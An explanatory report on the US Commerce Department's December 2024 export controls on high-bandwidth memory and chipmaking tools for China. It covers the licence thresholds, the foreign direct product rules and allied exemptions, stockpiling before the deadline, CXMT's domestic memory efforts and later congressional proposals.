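# The December 2024 US export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, and their critics

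## What the rules were for and why their delay mattered

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued a package of rules against China's chip industry. The rules barred the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of every advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chip. They also widened earlier controls on the machines that make chips, claimed authority over many such machines built outside the United States, and put 140 more companies and institutions on a trade blacklist. Some critics complained that the package came late and left gaps, while toolmakers and allied governments objected to its costs and reach. The delay mattered because of what China could buy in the meantime.

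### Chips, memory and tools

An AI chip is several chips in one package. A processor in the middle, often a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind Nvidia sells, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data. Each stack is made of layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, joined by tiny vertical connections through the silicon. Ordinary memory reaches the processor through narrow channels across a circuit board. An HBM stack lies right next to the processor and has many more channels than ordinary memory does, as Grunewald and Akula (2026) explain in *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

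A processor can calculate only with data it has received. If the memory delivers a tenth of the data the processor could use, the processor sits idle nine-tenths of the time, and most of the money spent on it is wasted. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that no company with 100,000 GPUs can tolerate processors that do nothing 90 percent of the time. HBM accounts for roughly half of an Nvidia AI chip's manufacturing cost.

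SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97% of the world's HBM. In 2024, China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was still working on a generation of HBM that the South Korean companies first produced in 2016.

The market for chipmaking tools is almost as concentrated. Five companies hold 80–85% of it, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The Netherlands has never let ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, go to China, so Chinese firms make their best chips with an older type, immersion DUV lithography, by printing a single layer in several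 passes.

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular customer. US controls on chips mostly work by requiring a licence and announcing in advance how BIS will treat applications. For advanced HBM bound for China, the policy is a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. Under a foreign direct product rule, the licence requirement can also cover a foreign-made item, even if it never enters the US, because US technology or tools helped to make it or one of its parts. Samsung and SK Hynix both use American tools, so BIS can require licences for their memory.

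### The gap left by the 2022 and 2023 controls

BIS imposed its first broad chip controls on China in October 2022. They required licences for powerful AI chips, for computers containing them, and for certain tools used to make advanced-node chips, meaning logic or memory chips that pass BIS's technical thresholds. They also limited the help Americans could give to making advanced-node chips in China. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, later admitted that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right" for AI chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a competitive model. In October 2023 BIS changed the performance measure, added more tools and extended the chip controls to more countries through which China might have obtained the chips. Estevez gave this account in January 2025, in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in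 Protecting Critical Technology*.

Neither round stopped the sale of HBM to China as a whole. A Chinese company that could no longer buy Nvidia's best chip could still buy the memory used in it and pair it with its own processor, as Huawei did with Samsung's memory and its Ascend processors. Chinese chipmakers also kept buying foreign-built tools that depended on US technology, and Allen's industry sources described a network of shell companies that deceived American exporters about where their equipment was going.

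### What the December package contained

The new rules had five main parts:

- A licence requirement for advanced HBM going to arms-embargoed countries, a BIS grouping of 24 states that includes China, and to Macau. It also covers companies with headquarters in those places, wherever they take delivery.
- New controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software.
- Two new foreign direct product rules for tools built abroad. One applies to tools bound for the arms-embargoed countries or Macau, the other to dealings with named companies.
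- 140 additions to the Entity List, the US blacklist of companies and institutions to which exports need a licence, and changes to 14 existing entries.
- Eight new "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must look into before shipping.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it wanted to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry able to do without foreign suppliers. The bureau's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), ties HBM to AI models that could aid military intelligence, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

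Delay hurts these objectives in different ways. Each memory stack can be used in only one AI chip, so a stockpile is enough for only a limited number of chips. A chipmaking tool can work for years, given spare parts and servicing, so any tools China imported before a ban would go on making chips after it.

### From February to December

By February 2024, CXMT had ordered and received American and Japanese tools suitable for making HBM, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished as *China's CXMT aims to build country's first advanced memory chips for AI*. No US control covered that equipment at the time, and an industry executive told Nikkei that CXMT was keen to secure it although its HBM was not ready for mass production. Allen connects the purchases with suggestions by American commentators that HBM was the logical next target for controls. But Nikkei's sources also said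 that since mid-2023 the US government had been granting Applied Materials and Lam Research licences to ship production tools to CXMT. Those sales had government approval, so they cannot be blamed on the delay in writing the rules.

On 31 July Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, that a new rule would appear in August. Its sources said the draft would extend US control over foreign-made tools, under terms that could bring a machine under US law because of a single chip inside it, and would add about 120 entries to a blacklist. They also expected limits on HBM. No rule appeared that month.

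Huawei, Baidu and a number of start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM before the controls were issued, Reuters reported on 6 August in a story Dawn printed as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). One source put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% for the first half of the year. Purchases had been climbing since early 2024, before the July leak, so the leak can at most have sped up the buying. Not all of the buying was stockpiling, since Huawei needed Samsung's memory for the chips it was making at the time.

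BIS finally published the rules on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of the provisions, including the HBM ban. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China between the two dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million would equip about 1.6 million of these chips. Grunewald and Akula estimate that the 7 million stacks alone were probably worth more than $1 billion.

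Seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, so the stacks shipped during the grace period may have covered more than a year of production. The estimate is uncertain because Patel and colleagues assign the 7 million to the one-month gap but also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so some of the shipments may have left before 2 December. Even half the number would have supplied Huawei for about six months. The stockpile only delayed a shortage. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, called HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production.

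The figures for tools are harder to interpret. China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, the House Select Committee on the CCP found. Foreign suppliers generally attribute the surge to Chinese investment in older kinds of chip, and an expanding factory needs tools whether or not a ban is coming. But customs data indicate that Chinese buyers also moved to more advanced machines. The average price of the lithography machines China imported rose by over 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the price of ASML's comparable machines rose only about 20% worldwide, according to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. That shift peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off during 2024, after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had tightened their rules. It is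 therefore better evidence of how slow the earlier controls were than of the effect of the wait for the December package.

CXMT is the clearer case. Patel and colleagues write that it bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but BIS then left it off. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis concluding that CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

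### Speed against agreement

Allen thinks that a process this slow and this prone to leaks defeats itself. The United States and its allies update their chip controls about once a year, while Chinese companies place large and risky orders within weeks. In 2020, Huawei stockpiled several years' supply of American chips before tighter restrictions took effect. Stockpiling reduces the harm to Chinese buyers and also to American sellers, who get one last round of orders. In Allen's view, it also makes it less painful for China to build its own industry, which is the greatest long-term threat. Allen prefers quick, simple and frequently revised rules to an elaborate one that comes too late, and regards delaying rules for consultation as a policy choice like any other. In April 2025, Allen told a House panel that China often gets too much time to adjust, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make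 Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reported.

The officials who wrote the rules worried instead that China would buy from suppliers in allied countries. On 7 December 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the Reagan National Defense Forum, in remarks that CSIS quoted, that any rule she issued had to make "damn sure" Chinese buyers could not just turn to Japanese, Korean or European suppliers, and that this was why she had to work with allies. At the same forum a year earlier, she had asked what good it did to stop American companies from earning money if China could get the technology from Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Secretary Raimondo*. Thea Kendler, who ran BIS's licensing side, also told Congress in January 2024 that the work goes less well without allies (Kendler (2024), in *Protecting Emerging Technologies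 for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*).

Raimondo's worry had a basis in fact. The House committee found that as Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers, foreign ones earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies. *New Investigation Reveals US and Allied Companies Boosted CCP's Semiconductor*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, reports that China supplied between 36% and 44% of each big toolmaker's revenue in 2024. A foreign direct product rule can in principle override an ally's reluctance, but Estevez warned against using it "willy-nilly" when negotiation could produce an agreement, particularly on a country that hosts US forces and might have to face an adversary's missiles.

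BIS also had more mundane reasons to be slow. According to Estevez, its core budget had stayed roughly flat since 2010, while its rules had grown to some 250 pages. The rules are that long partly because BIS tried to spare ordinary trade. It conceded that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls", so the simple rules Allen wants would probably have restricted more harmless sales.

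The case for patience is strong for tools, because Dutch and Japanese suppliers could take over orders that American ones had to refuse. Patel and colleagues observe that Japan and the Netherlands often need six months to match a US rule, or never do, and that Chinese firms use the interval for rush orders. The case is much weaker for memory. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, so foreign rivals had hardly any American business to pick up, and BIS could reach Korean memory through its existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

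Diplomacy explains the final month of delay least well, because the rules were already public. BIS said the later compliance dates gave companies time to classify their products and prepare. That is a fair reason for thousands of tool parts, but the three HBM manufacturers know exactly which generation of memory they sell and hardly needed four weeks. If the estimates are roughly right, more HBM reached China in those weeks than in all the months of rumour before them. Allen's argument is stronger on this point.

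### China's retaliation

China responded within a day. On 3 December 2024, its Ministry of Commerce announced that it would in principle no longer allow gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with both civilian and military uses to be exported to the United States. Chipmakers, arms manufacturers and other advanced industries depend on these materials. The same notice imposed stricter checks on graphite and banned the export of any dual-use goods to US military users. Rhodium Group noted that China was imitating the American rules by claiming authority beyond its own borders. A week later, Beijing opened an antimonopoly investigation of Nvidia, which Allen called thinly veiled retaliation.

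The minerals ban has become part of a wider trade bargain. China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and, on 24 November 2026, extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say the extension roughly matches the timing of the current US–China trade truce. The suspension never covered the ban on sales to the US military, which remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

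## The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its December rule that China's own AI chips "rely upon imported HBM", and that restricting it would slow Chinese attempts to make such chips at home. The ban is a licence requirement based on a stack's performance, with a narrow exception for old memory.

### The thresholds and a worked example

BIS measures a stack by its memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth in gigabytes per second (GB/s) divided by its area in square millimetres. A seller needs a licence to ship a stack with a density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre to China, Macau or any other arms-embargoed country. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. The limit applies to all DRAM above that density, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

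A chip designer could easily have got round a simple cap on bandwidth by surrounding the processor with more, smaller stacks, each slow enough to pass, at little extra cost. Dividing bandwidth by area removes that advantage. AnandTech's *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips* gives the dimensions of SK Hynix's first two generations of stack. The second, HBM2, has twice the bandwidth of the first but more than twice the area, so its density is lower, though both are over the limit. Micron's HBM3E, a current type, moves more than 1.2 terabytes a second from a package 11 millimetres square.

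| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix HBM, first generation | 128 | 39.94 | 3.2 | Licence, unless the exception applies |
| SK Hynix HBM2 | 256 | 91.99 | 2.8 | Licence, unless the exception applies |
| Micron HBM3E | over 1,200 | 121 | over 9.9 | Licence, no exception |

The ban covers SK Hynix's HBM2, so the seller must either obtain a licence or meet every condition of the exception, which is limited to stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. CSIS mistakes that limit for the threshold of the ban itself, as does The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, and on their reading HBM2 would not be banned. The difference is smaller in practice, because CSIS also describes strict conditions on the older memory, and officials told it that they meant to let HBM2 through under those conditions. The next type,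 HBM2E, is above the exception's limit, at between 3.7 and 4.6 by The Next Platform's estimate.

### What the exception allows

The conditions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* and explained in the December rule, are meant to keep old memory out of new AI chips:

- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of partner countries, and no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country.
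- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory itself, without a distributor. The memory must travel directly to the packaging site, the plant that joins it to a processor.
- The finished chip must stay below BIS's performance thresholds for AI chips, apart from some work allowed under a temporary licence. A Chinese plant that produces advanced-node chips may not do the packaging.
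- An American or allied packaging company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the named designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them before sending them on to the buyer.

If that count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must find out why before shipping anything more to the same customer or packaging site. If it cannot, it has 60 days to report the discrepancy to BIS, which expected about ten such reports a year.

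The seller has to apply for a licence for everything else, and the outcome depends mainly on who the buyer is. By default, BIS approves sales to companies based outside the arms-embargoed countries, such as a European firm with a plant in China. It refuses other sales by default, including those to a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam, an example CSIS gives.

### Korean memory and packaged memory

Nearly all the HBM that China imported came from South Korea, so a ban on American exports alone would have achieved very little. BIS restricted the Korean memory using the foreign direct product rule it had written in 2022 for advanced computing. The rule applied because Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools to make all their chips.

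The ban stops at memory that is already part of something else. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, and processing is the main function of the result, BIS judges the whole chip by the rules for processors. Those rules measured how much arithmetic a chip could do, in total and relative to its area. They did not limit its memory. (Fixing a stack to a simple control chip does not count as packaging it with a processor, so that product remains under the ban.)

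Nvidia's H20 benefited from this. Nvidia had designed it for China after the October 2023 controls, with a processor slow enough to stay under the thresholds and a large amount of fast HBM. The December rule therefore left it legal, although the same HBM stacks sold separately would have needed a licence. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory bandwidth, but that summer it said it would grant licences. The Trump administration later decided to let China buy the more powerful H200 as well. Grunewald and Akula point out that the H200 has considerably more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips.

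BIS excluded memory inside finished chips from the ban, arguing that its controls on those chips already dealt with it. The exclusion makes sense as a way of holding back China's chip industry, because HBM in an Nvidia chip does not help Huawei make chips, and a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's. Grunewald and Akula describe this as part of the reasoning behind the H200 decision, and they argue that it works only if Huawei remains short of HBM. The exclusion is much harder to defend if the aim is to limit the computing power available for Chinese AI, which BIS also gave as a reason for the rule.

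### Samsung, SK Hynix and their factories in China

Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix. Perhaps 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue came from China, and Huawei relied less on SK Hynix. South Korea's industry ministry reacted mildly in December 2024. It expected some effect on Korean HBM producers, but said they could reduce it by switching to exports that US rules still allowed.

Memory makers soon made up much of the business they lost to the ban, because demand for HBM was strong elsewhere. The Next Platform had predicted that the ban would leave more HBM for other buyers. Memory makers moved so much production from ordinary DRAM to HBM that the cost of DRAM rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Grunewald and Akula.

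The two companies were more worried about their factories in China, which make a large part of their ordinary memory chips and depend on American tools. Since 2023, standing authorisations had let these factories receive such tools without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025, BIS said it would withdraw the authorisations at the end of the year. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or technical upgrades. Shortly before the deadline, the US government gave both companies annual approval for their 2026 shipments instead.

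This decision was separate from the HBM ban, and the factories do not make the stacks that Huawei wants. But it gives both companies another reason to obey the ban, because they need US permission every year to equip the factories and could lose it if they were caught selling HBM to a Chinese chip designer.

### Where Huawei's memory comes from

The research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C and found HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020. Their statement could still be true if other buyers passed the memory on, since a teardown can show who made a memory stack but not who sold it or when. The findings are also consistent with the stockpile that Chinese companies built up in 2024.

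Production forecasts suggest how much that stockpile mattered. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Patel and colleagues forecast that production would fall from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 unless smuggled memory or CXMT made up the difference. Notebookcheck was less pessimistic, estimating that Huawei could make at most about a million 910Cs in 2026, though it too named HBM as the main bottleneck. Huawei was reportedly aiming for about 600,000.

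These forecasts count somewhat different things. Huawei was also constrained by its supply of processors, not just memory. Many of its processors came from a stock of 2.9 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon before packaging, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months of September 2025, after which Huawei would have to rely on processors made in China. It thought Chinese factories could supply enough of them and that memory would be the tighter limit. If it was too optimistic about those factories, part of any shortfall in 2026 would be due to a lack of processors rather than the HBM ban.

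Prices in 2026 point to a shortage of memory. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT accelerator card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. HBM was in short supply worldwide, so higher prices alone do not prove that the ban was working. Better evidence came in October, when Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Buyers pay that extra cost because they cannot use official channels, and the ban is the obvious reason why they cannot.

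Some of the unofficial supply has come through the exclusion for packaged memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly shipped Samsung's HBM to China attached to very simple processors, so that buyers could remove and reuse it. BIS had required exporters to count the stacks of old HBM2 that came back from a Chinese packaging site, but its December rule had no such check on newer memory already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis judged that the trade had stopped after the revenues of the companies involved returned to normal, but this evidence is indirect and concerns only one route. Grunewald and Akula think further diversion is likely while foreign HBM remains so much better and more plentiful than Chinese HBM. They want BIS to warn chip and packaging companies about suspicious orders, and Congress to pay rewards to people who report smuggling.

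Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025 without saying who would make it. Grunewald and Akula thought the manufacturer might be CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reports that Huawei is shipping this HBM from a still unnamed source, and that no Chinese manufacturer produces HBM in volume. If both statements are right, either Huawei is shipping modest quantities or some of the silicon under its label comes from abroad, but public evidence does not settle which.

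Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and its strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The HBM ban is only partly responsible for this gap, since Chinese factories also lack the best lithography machines, and better memory would not make Huawei's processors any faster at arithmetic. A shortage of memory is the main reason Huawei cannot make up for weak chips by building many more of them.

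### CXMT's attempt to replace the imports

The best long-term test of the ban is whether China can make HBM itself. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. On 28 October, Reuters reported that only about 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips met their specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Both figures came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and SK Hynix did not supply its own figure. Later accounts, including Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*, repeat these figures without independently confirming them.

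At those yields, CXMT would have to start between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. One source said it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests. CXMT had sent samples, including a version meant to improve yields, to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of the year. Samsung was by then selling the next generation, HBM4, and sending customers samples of the one after that.

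Progress has also been slower than some outside analysts expected. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, enough for some 600,000 AI chips. Those figures are consistent only if they meant finished stacks, each of which contains several dies. They called the estimate highly uncertain, and it now looks much too high, since no Chinese company was producing in volume by late November.

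All this supports the view that the ban is holding China back. Chinese designers are short of memory and pay far more for what they can get, and the domestic replacement is late, expensive and a generation behind.

But the same facts can be read as signs that the ban helped to start a Chinese HBM industry. In 2024 CXMT was still working on a type of HBM from 2016, and two years later it was sending out samples of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. A chip designer that could order freely from SK Hynix would be unlikely to pay more for slower memory from a factory that throws away most of its output. The ban gives CXMT customers who will, and a manufacturer improves its yields largely by making chips and finding out what goes wrong. This objection concerns one of BIS's main aims, which was to stop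 China from building a chip industry that can do without foreign suppliers.

The timing weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. According to Reuters' sources, CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and had been buying suitable tools since before February of that year, when Samsung could still sell HBM to China. Beijing had wanted its own memory industry for much longer. CXMT also has income that doesn't depend on the ban. In the second quarter of 2026, when worldwide demand for HBM had pushed up the price of ordinary memory, it took 10% of the world's DRAM revenue and was the fourth-largest supplier. CXMT would probably have tried to make HBM without the ban, but the ban gave it a captive market sooner.

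So far the shortage has hurt China more than the captive market has helped it, because CXMT's output is too small to replace the imports. That could change if CXMT reaches mass production with better yields. Its chances of doing so depend heavily on the machines it already owns and those it can still buy, many of which come from Japan and the Netherlands.

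## The claim over foreign-made tools and the exemptions for allies

The US government normally has little authority over a machine that a Japanese company builds in Japan and sells to a factory in China. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over most advanced chipmaking tools made abroad, but exempted those shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries. The exemptions have been in dispute since, and two years later Congress was preparing a law to narrow them.

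### How one chip brings a tool under US law

BIS wrote two foreign direct product rules. The first covers the most advanced tools going to any arms-embargoed country or Macau, whoever the buyer is. These tools include advanced machines for etching patterns into silicon and depositing thin films on it, as well as the best lithography machines. Officials told CSIS that the rule covers immersion DUV lithography machines that perform at least as well as ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i, so some weaker models are not covered.

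The second rule concerns Footnote 5 companies, the Entity List companies that BIS links to China's production of advanced-node chips. Its list of tools is much longer than the first rule's, and many of them can make both old and advanced chips. The list omits the most advanced tools because the first rule already covers them for every buyer in China. The second rule applies if a Footnote 5 company takes any part in the deal, even as an intermediary, or if the tool will go into equipment that such a company makes or orders.

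A foreign-made tool on either list can come under US law if it is the direct product of US technology or software, if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment derives from US technology, or if it contains a component from such a plant.

The third way is new. In 2020 the US government claimed authority over chips made with American equipment, and used it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. BIS now also claims authority over chipmaking tools that contain such chips. If a Taiwanese factory uses an American machine to make a simple control chip, and a Japanese company puts that chip into an etching tool, the whole tool is subject to US export law, even though no American company designed or built any part of it.

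BIS also changed an older test based on American content. In most cases, a foreign product comes under US law only if American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For tools covered by the new rules, BIS lowered that threshold to zero if the tool contains a US-origin chip. A chip made in the United States therefore brings a tool under US law, just as a chip made abroad with American equipment does.

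Toolmakers may not know which machines their chip suppliers used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in Red Flag 26, one of the eight new warning signs. If a foreign-made tool is on one of the lists and contains at least one chip, the exporter must treat it as probably covered and resolve the question before shipping. BIS said its supply-chain data showed that American tools were so common in chip factories that it could presume every chip had been made with at least one. To show that a tool was not covered, an exporter would have to trace every chip in it through manufacture, testing and packaging.

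CSIS pointed out that the rules could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool made by any company, including a Chinese tool that contains only Chinese chips. US officials were aiming at companies in the United States and allied countries, which risk heavy penalties if they break US law, and did not expect Chinese companies to obey. Since almost any tool contains a chip, in practice the rules' reach depends on which exporters are exempt.

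### Which countries are exempt

The first rule has two exemptions. One is for companies in 33 listed countries: 25 of the 27 members of the European Union, plus Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under this rule, a company there can ship even the most advanced tools to China without a US licence, unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The other exemption is for companies in any country whose government has put the tool on its own control list and judges licence applications by the same policy as BIS.

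BIS does not require the 33 exempt countries to match US controls, although CSIS described Japanese and Dutch exports as exempt for as long as their home countries' controls do so. BIS justified the list by saying that these governments belong to international export control bodies, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the authority to control the relevant tools. If the Dutch government kept that authority but dropped its controls, ASML would remain exempt until BIS changed the rule.

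South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list of exempt countries, though all five are important to the tool industry. According to CSIS, none of them had equivalent controls when the rules came out.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants an advanced etching machine of a type the first rule covers, and the machine contains an ordinary chip made with American equipment.

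- A Japanese company ships it from Japan. The machine is subject to US law, but the company is in a listed country and needs no US licence. It may still need a Japanese one.
- A South Korean company ships it from South Korea. The company needs a US licence, because South Korea is not on the list and had no equivalent controls.
- A US company ships it from its plant in Malaysia. It also needs a licence, for the same reasons. CSIS reports that American toolmakers had greatly expanded their production abroad over the previous five years so that they could go on supplying China without breaking US law. The new rule removed any doubt that US controls applied to such sales.

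If the buyer is a Footnote 5 company, the first rule still governs this machine, so nothing changes. The answers differ for tools on the longer list, where the exporter's headquarters can matter as well as the place it ships from. BIS treats tools in category 3B993 more strictly than the rest of that list. The table shows when an exporter needs a US licence under the two rules, and adds a fourth exporter, a Japanese company with a plant in Malaysia.

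| Exporter | Most advanced tools, any buyer in China | 3B993 tools, Footnote 5 buyer | Other tools on the longer list, Footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No | No | No |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No |
| US company, from Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
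| Japanese company, from Malaysia | Yes | Yes | No |

For the longer list, BIS treats South Korea more leniently than Malaysia because it counts South Korea among a wider group of partner countries. American toolmakers complain of unequal treatment, partly because a US company and a Japanese company with neighbouring plants in Malaysia can face different rules when they sell the same tool to the same buyer.

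### The bargain with Japan and the Netherlands

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking tools but did not publish its terms. That July, Japan added immersion lithography machines and other advanced tools to its control list for exports to all regions. In September the Netherlands began to require export licences for ASML's better immersion machines.

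In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials had told allies they were considering a foreign direct product rule against Tokyo Electron and ASML if the companies kept giving China access to advanced technology. Two weeks later, Reuters' sources said that the coming rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In September the Dutch government took over export licensing for two of ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from Washington. In January 2025, six weeks after BIS issued its rules, the Dutch government announced further controls on equipment for measuring and inspecting chips.

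The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the threat had some effect on the Dutch. Japan's main controls came a year before the threat, so they can't have been a response to it. The two governments could also present their controls as their own decisions, which would have been harder if Washington had applied US law to their companies.

CSIS thought the Netherlands and Japan had some reason to be grateful for the new rules. ASML had threatened in early 2024 to move out of the Netherlands, and under the rules a company that moves production abroad can lose its exemption. This would discourage a move to Singapore or Malaysia, but not to France or Germany, which are both on the list of exempt countries.

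BIS left South Korea off the list of exempt countries, although South Korea had been led to expect better treatment. BIS's stated reason for the list doesn't explain the omission very well, since South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Officials gave CSIS a more convincing explanation, which was that they hoped the prospect of an exemption would persuade South Korea to join the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. They were concerned because South Korean companies could replace American suppliers of some deposition tools. But CSIS also suggested that the South Korean government might prefer to leave things as they were. If US law stopped a company such as the toolmaker SEMES from selling to China, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate against South Korea than if the South Korean government had imposed the ban.

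### What the exemptions leave open

Critics object most to the sales that remain legal. The Footnote 5 rule requires no licence for tools that Japanese and Dutch companies ship from their home countries, so only their own governments can stop them from selling tools on the longer list to blacklisted Chinese factories. Controls based on what the buyer intends to make are also easy to evade, because a factory making much older 28-nanometre chips could plausibly buy most of the tools needed for advanced 7-nanometre ones. SemiAnalysis, in a passage CSIS quoted, complained that American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers were selling China "basically every tool they offer". In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP therefore called for the United States and its allies to ban tool sales to China as a whole, rather than to particular companies.

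Servicing is a second gap. Both rules cover only goods, including some spare parts, so they do not apply to repair visits by Dutch engineers. Parts shipped from the Netherlands are also exempt. ASML can therefore help keep machines it sold to China years ago making advanced chips for as long as the Dutch government allows this.

China can also use foreign components to build its own tools. BIS requires a licence for a wide range of American components for chipmaking tools that a Chinese company is developing or producing. The two new rules apply to foreign-made parts only if BIS lists them as chipmaking equipment or as parts specially designed for it. A Chinese toolmaker can buy many other components from Japan or Europe, and the House committee wanted to restrict those too.

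Defenders of the exemptions answer that US legal claims accomplish little without allied help. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, whereas a Dutch licensing official can stop an ASML machine before it leaves the country. BIS had restricted some tools to make it harder for China to print a layer in several passes with immersion DUV machines, and US officials told CSIS that these restrictions would work best if allies adopted them too.

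This is a good argument for the most advanced tools, which Japan and the Netherlands were already largely restricting. It is weaker for the longer list, because BIS gave up its claim to tools shipped from those two countries without requiring either government to restrict the same tools. BIS therefore had no legal assurance of the cooperation that was supposed to justify the exemption.

### The MATCH Act

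Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 to address these gaps. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the act would target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their export controls. BIS set no such deadline when it exempted the 33 countries.

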